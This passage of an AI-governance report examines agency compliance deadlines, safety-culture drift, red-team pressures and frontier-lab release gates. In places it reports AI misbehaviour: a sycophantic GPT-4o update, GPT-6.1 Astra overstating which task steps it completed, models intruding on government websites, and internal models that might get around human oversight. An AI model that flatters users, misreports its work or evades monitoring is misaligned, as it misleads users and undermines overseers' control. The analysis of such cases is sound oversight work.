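The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, is one agency that has fallen far behind. The table compares the memo's deadlines with the SBA inspector general's findings, as described in FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

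| Task | Deadline | SBA in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Convene a governance board | July 2, 2025 | Not convened |
| Publish an AI strategy | September 30, 2025 | Not finished |
| Write a generative AI policy | December 29, 2025 | Not written |
| Apply minimum practices to high-impact uses | April 3, 2026 | No process for identifying such uses |

The board was almost 15 months late. Managers said they had spent the past year improving networks and other basic technology to make more advanced tools possible. But the SBA was already running pilots, and that order of work better suits an agency without AI.

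One pilot designed to detect fraud in pandemic loans was missing from the Small Business Administration's inventory. The inspector general thought the pilot was high-impact. The agency's managers disagreed, although it could flag people's loans as fraudulent.

The dispute is over whether the flag is the "principal basis" for acting on a loan. The inspector general is right if investigators usually accept the flag, but the managers have an argument if investigators gather fresh evidence on every flagged loan before acting, because the flag then only starts the inquiry. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so it isn't enough for the SBA to point to a human reviewer. The managers might have claimed the exemption for pilots, but it requires a certificate from the chief AI officer and a central record.

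Hiring raises the same problem. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026). But if a tool ranks 400 applicants and a manager reads only the top 20 before choosing whom to hire, the other 380 are rejected on the ranking alone.

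### The United Kingdom's public register

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires the public bodies it covers to publish records of how they use algorithms in decisions, who is responsible for each tool, what the risks are, and what they have done to reduce them. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025, and the OECD's 2026 report gives 131.

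The number of records has roughly quadrupled, but that doesn't show how complete the register is, because nobody outside government knows how many tools should be on it. The Dutch register has more than 1,300 algorithms, though the two countries may count different things. An internal list that every department had to keep would allow a better check. Only Australia, Canada and Estonia have one, according to the OECD, while ten other countries let agencies choose whether to contribute.

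A register may also be short for innocent reasons. Departments may use few tools that qualify, or may be slow to clear a record for publication because it describes a system that detects fraud. An auditor could check by sampling departments' software contracts and counting how many of the qualifying tools have a record.

### New bodies and missing budgets

India published AI governance guidelines in November 2025 and set up two bodies in April 2026 to help carry them out. One is the AI Governance and Economic Group, whose members include the government's chief economic adviser, its principal scientific adviser and the top civil servants of several departments. Business Standard reports that the other, an expert committee headed by the IT ministry's top civil servant, will brief the group on new capabilities, risks and gaps in regulation.

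Forming the group within five months was quick compared with Pakistan's AI council. Mint fairly counts both Indian bodies as progress on the guidelines, but their existence doesn't show that any ministry has changed a procedure. The governance group also has to steer money to selected AI projects that should show results in 12 to 18 months. That could give it influence over ministries, or it could make risk less urgent than funding on its agenda. India's copyright committee met often until its first paper was done, so it is worth checking again in a year.

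Many African governments have adopted AI strategies without saying how they will pay for them. Paul Kimumwe, writing for CIPESA, an African digital-rights organisation, finds that Kenya is the main exception. Its 2025–2030 strategy is costed at 152 billion Kenyan shillings over five years, or about 30 billion a year. But the 2026/27 national budget includes no money specifically for the strategy. The entire information technology sector gets 8.6 billion, mostly for broadband, digital skills and putting services online. Spending all of that on the AI strategy would cover less than 30% of its average annual cost.

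A strategy can have funding without a separate budget line. Rwanda funds individual projects, and Egypt and Mauritius rely on existing programme budgets. But without a separate line, parliament can't easily see whether anyone is paying for the work, and fewer than half of the countries in the EUROSAI audit had a clearly defined AI budget. Kimumwe also warns about divided responsibilities. In Rwanda, an office in the technology ministry leads the work, the utilities regulator writes ethical guidelines, and the cybersecurity authority oversees data protection, so one AI system could involve all three.

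In an audit included in the EUROSAI report, Israel's state comptroller found that an AI plan by hundreds of volunteer experts never reached a government discussion, and that a second plan got about a fifth of its recommended budget. By the end of 2023, the government had used only 40% of the money for the first phase of the AI programme (220 million of 550 million shekels). The body in charge of carrying out the programme operated voluntarily and had no authority over budgets. Most of the money was meant for research, computing power and language models, so the audit is evidence about administration more than about safety. The comptroller also found that the government had still not approved the principles for regulating AI that two ministries had drafted.

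### Which mechanisms moved agencies

The cases suggest what each mechanism can do, but the evidence is limited. No study has compared agencies that faced a deadline with similar agencies that didn't, and the US government used several mechanisms at once.

The deadlines seem to have worked better when there was a penalty for missing them. In April 2026 an agency with a non-compliant system was supposed to stop using it, and Labor and Veterans Affairs reported withdrawing some systems. The deadline for a governance board had no comparable penalty, and the SBA missed it by more than a year. But a penalty also gives agencies a reason to reclassify a system to avoid the deadline.

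Naming a chief AI officer gives the White House and reporters someone to ask. FedScoop found that most agencies' 2025 compliance plans made this officer responsible for tracking high-impact uses, though agencies differed in how carefully they decided which uses qualified. An officer without money or staff can do little more than compile answers. The IRS lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, according to a GAO report cited by FedTech. So money is probably necessary, but Israel's unspent budget suggests it isn't enough.

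Public registers let outsiders notice changes. Reporters could see that the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency had relabelled systems because both had published earlier versions of their lists. But the SBA's inventory left out the fraud pilot, so readers could not have learned about it there. The disagreement over the pilot was exposed only by an inspector general, who could question the agency's managers. Audit is slower than the other mechanisms and usually covers only a few agencies at a time, but it was the only one here that compared official records with what staff were doing. The SBA accepted all six of its inspector general's recommendations, which will stay open until the agency provides evidence that it has carried them out.

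### How much to leave to local officials

One argument for discretion is that OMB can't know what thousands of AI systems do in practice, whereas the people who run a benefits office know which errors hurt claimants and which are harmless. If every use of Copilot needed the same review as a tool that reads breast scans, staff would have less time to review the scan tool. The OECD recommends controls proportionate to risk, and warns that strict rules without enough skills and infrastructure can make officials avoid AI altogether. That does harm when the service without AI is slow or error-prone.

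Officials also face too many rules to give each one full attention. By July 2025, GAO had identified 94 AI requirements that applied across the US government or had government-wide implications. Lipsky's argument suggests that overloaded staff will choose among such rules anyway, so it may be better to tell them openly which choices they can make.

The case against local discretion is that officials often have an interest in what they decide. The White House memo lets agencies authorise trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept the risk of an AI use, and encourages agencies to choose officials accountable for the programme's results. These officials understand the work best, but they also gain most from keeping the tool and may lose a year's progress if they call it high-impact. Discretion can also lead to unequal treatment. If similar software flags two people for fraud,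 they might have different rights of appeal because two agencies interpret "principal basis" differently.

The two sides disagree more about who decides that a system needs no test than about how to test it. A benefits office knows its claimants, so it can reasonably choose its own test cases, but it has a much weaker claim to exempt itself from testing. The memo partly addresses this by requiring officials to give a written reason, which the chief AI officer can reject. A stronger version would have someone outside the programme check a random sample of the exclusions each year, including systems that never entered the inventory.

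Governments can also learn from agencies before they make a rule binding. Australia tested a draft impact assessment with 21 volunteer agencies from September to November 2024, and in late 2025 it made the assessment compulsory for certain uses. The trial gave officials a chance to point out unworkable questions, though the form may work less well in agencies that did not volunteer.

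## Deadlines, staffing and unheeded warnings

A team can accept a safety rule, know how to follow it, and still drop it within a year. Suppose the security team at the coding-assistant company makes all 3,000 attempts to get ransomware for the first release. The second release is running late, so everyone agrees to cut the attempts by a fifth, just this once. Nothing goes wrong. The schedule is tight again for the third release, so the team cuts the remaining 2,400 attempts by another fifth. After eight cuts, the team makes about 500 attempts. If none succeeds, the team can conclude only that the true success rate is probably below 0.6%, which is six times the company's limit.

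The smaller test is also more likely to miss dangerous behavior. Suppose a version produces ransomware in 0.3% of attempts, three times the limit. Testers would almost certainly get ransomware at least once in 3,000 attempts, but they would have a 22% chance of getting none in 500. The cuts can therefore help produce a run of clean results that makes them look harmless.

### How exceptions become ordinary

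The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of process the *normalisation of deviance*. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is about the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was never supposed to damage them, but engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, concluded that a margin of safety remained, and accepted a little damage as normal. When they found more damage after later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted and raised the limit again.

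Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures and documented their decisions, whereas a common explanation of the disaster was that they had knowingly gambled to keep to the launch schedule. The people involved regarded the shuttle's fault as a risk they had analysed and approved, although outsiders later saw only that it had flown with a known fault. If Vaughan is right, punishing rule-breakers would have done little, because there were few, and comparing each decision with the original design standard, not just with the previous flight, would have helped more.

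The earlier safe flights were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme. Even if every flight had carried a 2% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 62%.

On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their data, which was patchy, and the company's own managers overruled them. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was dangerous, when managers should have required proof that it was safe.

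Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described where the pressure comes from in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured work as taking place within three limits, beyond which the organisation goes broke, staff have more work than they can bear, or accidents happen. Managers demand efficiency to avoid going broke, and staff look for easier ways to do the job to avoid being overworked. Both tendencies move work towards the accident limit. People notice costs and workload every day, but they may not notice a missing safeguard while the others still hold.

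Both accounts are hard to test. Rasmussen's is a conceptual model with no measurements, and Vaughan studied one case whose outcome she already knew. Organisations often relax rules without any accident, and sometimes they are right to. One way to tell drift from learning is to look at the reason for the exception. The coding-assistant company could reasonably run fewer attempts if it had evidence that 1,500 well-chosen ones find as much as 3,000 ordinary ones, but not just because it ran fewer last month and nothing happened.

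### Launch dates and metrics

Two interview studies from 2023 and 2024 describe how these pressures affected safety and ethics staff in technology companies. Their findings are now partly out of date, because most AI laws did not yet apply at the time.

The earlier study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), draws on about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars, and on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at companies with at least 6,000 employees. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of the 25 refused to be recorded. The study may therefore have missed the people with most to lose by talking, although people with a grievance may also have been keener to take part.

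Engineers and product managers mostly said they wanted to help the ethics staff. But they put launches first, and reviewers often saw a product only when it was ready to ship. One interviewee said that "quarterly goals will get in the way". Companies also rewarded staff for improving metrics such as user engagement. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief on the same interviews, reports that a recommendation that might hurt those metrics needed irrefutable quantitative evidence. Ethics staff could rarely provide it because their companies didn't collect the right data. The Challenger engineers faced a similar burden of proof. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on.

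For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies between February and July 2023. They asked separately whether the staff had established new procedures and whether those procedures changed products. The staff had a lot of control over measuring problems but much less over fixing them. Unlike measuring a problem, fixing it takes time away from the product team's existing plans. At one company that already had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist brought in to help with a major launch had three months and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

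Product teams typically worked towards goals two weeks to three months away, while ethics teams wanted to plan much further ahead. So product teams tended to choose quick patches over repairs to the underlying system. Before some public demonstrations, one company introduced a list of blocked terms that broke other systems. Some ethics staff could not find out when products would launch. Others had to write their own scripts to collect a product's outputs because the product team had not given them access to the version customers would use. Interviewees also said companies had known about some of the generative AI product problems that later made the news, but had not made fixing them a priority.

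Several of the ethics staff interviewed saw their job as providing information, not making the final decision, and one thought it right that product managers should weigh that information against usefulness and cost. That view is reasonable when the company has no settled policy, but less convincing once its leaders have adopted a specific rule, because they have then already made the trade-off and a product manager who makes it again is overruling them.

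### Testers under pressure to lose

A 2025 study by Ren and colleagues found similar problems in red teaming. Their 17 interviewees in China included company testers, contractors and university researchers. They were 26 years old on average, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. Eleven described testing that began only after the software was built, and four described testing just before release. A serious finding at that point means expensive rework and a late launch.

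On the fifth day of one exercise, a manager hinted that the testers should let the system's defenders win. In a test of weather-prediction software, the testers found that they could pause sensors linked to the AI. Leaders ordered them to stop the attacks, although the defenders had no way to fix the weakness. The testers were also in a weak position to argue. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another testing team consisted of four part-time interns.

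Some of the behaviour was deliberate rather than the result of drift. An engineer at an e-commerce company said it aimed to be the second least compliant because regulators would probably go after only the worst offender. Changing that strategy would take a higher chance of being caught, since extra time for testing wouldn't affect it.

Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this is, but they extend the earlier findings to another country and to technical safety testing. They are also consistent with the review of 161 studies described earlier.

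The biggest change since 2023 is probably that California and other states now require large developers to have a safety framework. Ahlawat and colleagues found that legal requirements were the most effective way to change a product team's plans. One interviewee thought that a single lawyer could override "any amount of executive disgruntlement". The new laws should therefore give safety staff a stronger argument, but only for what the laws cover. Some interviewees already complained that compliance was taking time from other problems, such as explaining to users how a system makes decisions.

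### Warnings inside OpenAI

Concerns about staffing at OpenAI go back at least to 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employee who described the Bing test in India, told Fortune (2024) that, by his own count, about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks) and only about 16 were left. He thought people were "individually giving up". Another Fortune article (2024), based on unnamed sources, reported that pressure to launch GPT-4o and o1 was straining the research and safety teams.

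In September 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned that models were poorly monitored during testing and had been told that the tests had to keep to schedule. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach supports the substance of the warning, because the evaluations that went wrong lacked the monitors that the company used elsewhere. The claim about the schedule rests on the newspaper's reporting. If it is accurate, tests could go ahead without monitors by default, and employees who objected had to justify a delay.

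David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In October 2026, after resigning, he published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In a passage quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the level of care he believes is needed.

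Robinson mainly criticised what OpenAI calls *iterative deployment*, in which the company releases a system and strengthens its safeguards when problems emerge. In NDTV Profit's summary, he argued that this approach allows failures, which could become more serious as AI becomes more capable. Robinson wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. He also wanted new science to ensure that significantly more capable systems behave safely when nobody is watching, with that science in place before anyone builds them.

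OpenAI answered that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. An example from July 2026 gives some support to both sides. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. The pause fits OpenAI's account of what it does, but the company learned what to test for by letting the model fail first, which is the method Robinson objects to.

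A serious argument for iterative deployment is that nobody can anticipate every failure, and a small trial can reveal one while it does little harm. This argument depends on the trial staying small. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal evaluation and still harmed another company, so testing a model internally is not enough to limit the harm.

Outsiders can't easily check Robinson's claim about OpenAI's culture, even though it draws on experience of 12 launches. OpenAI could make its side easier to check by publishing how many days of safety testing it planned and carried out for each launch, and which tests it shortened. If the sprint is real, the planned and actual days of testing should differ most before the busiest launches.

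### Reserved time and staff

The most direct solution is to give safety work its own staff and scheduled time. Ahlawat and colleagues recommend assigning engineers to ethics teams permanently, because a team that can build a fix itself depends less on the product team's goodwill. They also found companies that made release reviews optional at first and later compulsory, with the leadership's support. The optional period gave reviewers time to improve the process and product teams time to get used to it. This evidence comes from the people who ran the reviews. It concerns product teams' cooperation and doesn't show whether fewer customers were harmed.

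Companies can easily hire too few people even when they try to match staff to the workload. Suppose the ransomware test takes the security team four working days, and a new version arrives every five working days on average. The team is busy only 80% of the time, but when two versions arrive close together, one has to wait. If arrivals are random, the average wait is *uS*/(2(1 − *u*)), where *S* is the length of a test and *u* is the share of time the team is busy. Here that comes to eight working days, twice the length of the test. Product managers who regularly face that wait will soon ask for exceptions.

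A second team working in parallel would cut the average wait to less than a day. Each team would then be testing only 40% of the time, which is hard to defend when the company is looking for savings. The company can fill the spare time with work the teams can interrupt, such as writing new tests. If it fills the time with work that has its own deadlines, the queue will return.

Staff reserved for safety work also need protection from reorganisations. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed were laid off before or after the interviews. At one company, a volunteer took over some of the work of a senior ethics employee who had been laid off. A framework could require the company to name a new owner for each safety task before it moves or dismisses the current one.

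### Safety targets in performance reviews

Product managers will give more time to safety if their performance reviews depend on it. Some ethics teams in *Minimum Viable Ethics* agreed on joint targets with product teams, which helped them get more consistent cooperation. A shared target helps because the product manager no longer loses anything by spending a week on a fix.

If the coding-assistant company rewards managers for having no failed ransomware tests, they will want fewer attempts and weaker testers. It would be safer to reward them for completing the full 3,000 attempts before the release decision and for fixing what the testers find, so that a failed test doesn't count against them. Even this target covers only the dangers that somebody has thought to test for. Ali and colleagues give a similar warning about laws that set numerical thresholds for fairness, since one measure may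 not suit every product.

Ahlawat and colleagues also suggest tracking how often a fairness measure crosses its limit and the company approves the change anyway. Doing the same for safety tests would count exceptions directly. It would reveal the drift at the coding-assistant company only if the company counted a shortened test as an exception and compared it with the original 3,000 attempts instead of last month's total. Each exception should also expire after one release, so the team has to argue for it again.

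### Inside the product team or outside it

Safety specialists who work inside a product team learn about plans early. They know the launch date, have access to the real product, and can suggest a different design before the team builds the wrong one. Many of the difficulties that Ahlawat and colleagues describe come from working outside the product team. One applied scientist's team had tried working closely with several product teams, but it joined each project at a different stage and with a different amount of access. Placing specialists in a product team therefore helps only if it is clear when they will join and what they can access.

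But specialists who work inside a team come to share its assumptions and its deadline. One tester told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults that follow from the training, which makes them less creative and more predictable. If the product manager also writes the specialist's performance review, the specialist risks a worse review by objecting to a launch.

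NASA's experience is an argument for keeping safety decisions independent of schedule and cost. In 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The official investigators concluded that the agency had repeated the pattern of Challenger. They recommended that a separate technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost, decide on all exceptions to technical requirements.

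An AI company can compromise less by dividing the work. Specialists inside the product team would help design safeguards, and people who had no part in the design would run the final test and decide on exceptions. The head of safety would set the inside specialists' pay and review their performance, and the specialists would move to another product every year or two. This costs more, and the outside testers will need time to learn the product. A small company that can't afford two groups should probably keep its one specialist inside and hire an outsider for the final test, since a design mistake is hard to fix in the last week before release.

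### Channels for raising concerns

A specialist who notices that a rule isn't being followed still has to tell someone, which can be risky. In interviews by Ali and colleagues, people who raised ethical problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. In 2024, current and former OpenAI staff alleged in an open letter that a culture of retaliation had silenced safety concerns (Futurism's *We basically failed at the process*). Platformer described a subtler response, in which technology companies dissolve the critics' team in a reorganisation and announce that its work is now everyone's responsibility, which leaves the work without an owner.

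California's SB 53 bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against employees who work on critical safety risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them monthly on their reports, and share the reports with the company's officers and directors every quarter. Poor monitoring of tests might not count as a serious enough danger until something has gone wrong. An employee who reported it would have a stronger case if the company's published framework promised monitoring, because the act requires the company to follow its framework.

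Some evidence from other industries suggests that internal reporting channels help. Stubben and Welch, in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), found that US companies whose staff used such systems more later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. Staff may trust the channels more at well-run companies, so the study doesn't prove that reporting prevented the lawsuits and fines. It does suggest that managers shouldn't treat a rise in reports as bad news.

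A reporting channel can help with deadlines only if reports reach someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch and who answers before it. A monthly update is too slow for a test that starts later that week. The coding-assistant company could require a written answer within two working days, with a reason if the work continues and a copy to the safety committee. Reports will often be hard to keep anonymous, because only three or four people may know enough about a test to complain about it. The company therefore also needs to track those people's reviews, pay and jobs over the following year.

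## Release decisions and who can stop a product

A tester's warning can change a launch only if it reaches someone with the authority to stop the launch. Companies that put this authority in writing usually attach it to a release gate. At the coding-assistant company, the gate is where the company decides whether to hold back the new version because of a bad result in the ransomware test.

### From trigger to record

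OpenAI's release gate is a useful example because the company's *Preparedness Framework* describes most of its steps. The gate applies to a planned release if the model might reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't already cover. This includes every frontier model meant for outside customers. It can also include a system that only staff use, an old model that customers may now retrain, or a small update that turns out to be surprisingly capable. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the gate applies.

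Staff then run automated tests, each with a warning score set in advance. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most powerful settings, because a determined attacker may get past the refusals. If the results are unclear, the group can ask for slower work, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, since attackers may later find better ways to draw them out.

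The evidence goes into two reports. The Capabilities Report gives the test results, and the Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each one, how well they work, and how much risk remains. OpenAI doesn't specify who writes the reports, which matters because people who built a safeguard will probably describe it more favorably than people who tried to break it.

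At OpenAI, the advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision. According to OpenAI (2025), the board's Safety and Security Committee can also delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns.

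OpenAI keeps a record of the reports, the group's decision and its reasons. Employees can ask for a summary, and for major releases the company promises to publish its reasoning. But the chief executive doesn't have to answer the group in writing after rejecting its advice. The leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and members serve one-year terms, so it could decline to reappoint a member who objects often.

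### Three decision chains compared

Anthropic and Google DeepMind arrange the same steps differently. The table is based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, July 8 version), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, April 17 version), and OpenAI's framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A Risk Report every 3–6 months, plus an extra analysis for a significantly more capable model | A release that could reach a threshold existing safeguards don't cover | The first outside release of a frontier model, and later versions after a material change |
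| Writes the assessment | In-house subject experts | Not named | Not named |
| Advises | Staff, and usually outside experts | Safety Advisory Group | Not named |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Can overrule | Not named, but the board and trust must approve some reports | Board | Not named |
| Record | Risk Report and internal feedback | Both reports, and the group's decision and reasons | Assessment of remaining risk, with a fuller safety case at the critical levels |

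Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is accountable for carrying out the policy. The officer and the chief executive approve each Risk Report together, so the officer comes closer to having a veto than OpenAI's advisers do. But Anthropic has not published a rule for what happens when the two disagree, so it is unclear how strong the veto is.

Normally they decide first, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must approve the report. This is a good rule, because a company in a race can use that argument for almost any release.

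Google DeepMind doesn't name its "governance function", which could be a panel of safety researchers or a meeting of product executives. Google says it has clearly allocated responsibilities internally, and it may well have. But an outsider who learned that an executive had approved a model couldn't tell whether that executive was the right person to approve it. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and notes that the framework relies on internal judgment.

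### The flattering GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained the failure in a May 2 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

The update had done well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version and the company compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's launch tests measured flattery. The company trusted the test results over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings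 had contributed to the problem.

The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this fault, because people tend to like being flattered. The Preparedness Framework didn't help either, since flattery isn't one of its three categories of severe harm. The testers therefore had no written condition to cite and no right to hold back the launch, so their doubts counted only as one opinion against several good scores.

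In response, OpenAI changed its launch rules. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if nobody could measure them exactly and the A/B results looked good. Someone would also have to explicitly approve the model's behavior before each launch.

This gives testers' doubts a formal place in the decision but leaves open how much doubt is enough to stop a release. Suppose 20 testers try a good version and each has a 10% chance of disliking it. At least one will object 88% of the time, so a company that let any objection block a launch would release very little. It could instead require that three testers report the same fault independently, or have a named person investigate every objection and record the outcome.

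### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

By contrast, OpenAI called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 29, 2026. Mother Jones reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps of a task it had and hadn't carried out. Jain also described a fault that people in the industry call laziness, in which a model takes shortcuts to an easy answer instead of doing a thorough job.

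Jain gave the reason for the decision, but Mother Jones doesn't name who made it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives launch decisions to the chief executive or a delegate, but it covers three categories of severe harm, and a model that overstates its own work falls outside them. The 2025 launch rules fit this case better because they list deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release. It is not publicly known whether anyone at OpenAI invoked them.

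The GPT-4o testers had only an impression, but in September the safety staff could compare the new model with the one it was supposed to replace. The condition that a new model be no less honest than the last version is easy to apply, and a failure is hard to dispute, but it works only if the last version was honest enough.

OpenAI also lost relatively little by cancelling, because customers already had GPT-6 Astra. The day before, the company had apologised for its models' intrusions into Australian government websites, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. This bad publicity may have influenced the decision more than the written conditions did. A cancellation when OpenAI had a lot to lose and was getting little bad publicity would be stronger evidence that the conditions matter.

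### What a written threshold did to Astra

A formal risk determination had delayed GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 the company determined that the model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI imposed extra monitoring and announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model, and judged the safeguards good enough for release.

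Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, and that the framework had committed it to do so. But the framework requires sufficient safeguards while OpenAI develops a Critical model, so the company has to stop only while they are missing. The threshold also wasn't the only cause, since OpenAI said it paused training after the Hugging Face breach, which might have forced a pause anyway.

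Still, the threshold changed the question from whether to slow down to whether the safeguards were sufficient, which had no published pass mark. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An attacker who made ten independent attempts on Astra would still have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Other safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, might then stop the attacker. But somebody at OpenAI had to decide that the safeguards together were enough, and a competitor or regulator with the same numbers might have decided differently.

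### Models that never reach the gate

Most gates apply before a model is released to customers, so a model used only inside the company can bypass them. OpenAI's framework includes internal agents that represent a substantial increase in capability. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Google DeepMind requires a review before high-risk internal use if a model might escape control or speed up AI research, but not if the only danger is misuse by people.

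If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of this kind than earlier models, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. By then, staff may have been using the model for a month or more. The Responsible Scaling Officer should already have approved the relevant decisions, but the analysis comes too late for outsiders to object to them.

OpenAI and Google have moved some checks earlier. OpenAI added an alignment test that Astra and similar models must pass before staff can use them. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety reviews, which already covered outside launches, to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities.

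A series of small updates can also get past a release gate. Suppose a company retests any version that is at least 20% more capable than the one before. Ten updates of 10% each would make the model about 2.6 times as capable without triggering a test. Google DeepMind avoids this by comparing each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so small gains add up until they count as a material change. OpenAI covers small updates if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, but that wording fits a sudden jump better than a gradual rise. A rule based on capability would also have missed the fault in the GPT-4o update, however carefully OpenAI applied it, because the fault was a change in the model's manner.

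Partners can also release a model to customers before the developer has cleared it, as OpenAI's staff said Microsoft did with Bing in India. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, which will help most if the contracts let Anthropic stop a partner's launch. Google DeepMind can skip its full assessment for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers, even if the model has reached a dangerous level. A company should set a maximum number of users when it approves such a trial, so that the trial can't grow past that limit without another decision.

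Finally, outsiders may get the safety documents too late to influence a release. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, and each describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A model that launches just after that date and is replaced within three months may never appear in one. Anthropic also publishes a system card, a safety account of an individual model, with each new release, and must provide an extra analysis if the new model is significantly more capable. The company may have finished its assessment before launch even if it published late. But if staff write the documents after the release decision, they know which conclusion they have to defend. Sending the board a dated copy before launch would remove most of that suspicion.

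### Changing the rule when it becomes hard to keep

A company whose model fails a condition can improve the model, delay it, or change the condition. Some changes to conditions are harmless. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains that the short interval had led to rushed work and that the delay had produced better tests. The explanation is believable, and the company had little reason to change the rule just to excuse a three-day delay.

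OpenAI's changes in April 2025 were larger. Until then it had promised not to release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). The new version of its framework allows the release of a more dangerous model if the safeguards are sufficient. It also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards when a competitor has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the competitor's release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. A company under pressure could still persuade itself that it met those conditions.

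### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic made a bigger change on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding protections are now mainly in the second group, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

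The main reason Anthropic's policy gives is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Whether a pause makes the world safer depends on how the other developers react. Suppose two developers each add one percentage point of catastrophic risk a year. If one pauses and the other's contribution rises to 1.5 points because it faces less competition from safer products, the total still falls from 2 points to 1.5. The total rises only if the other developer's contribution more than doubles. The policy does not estimate this effect, and it acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

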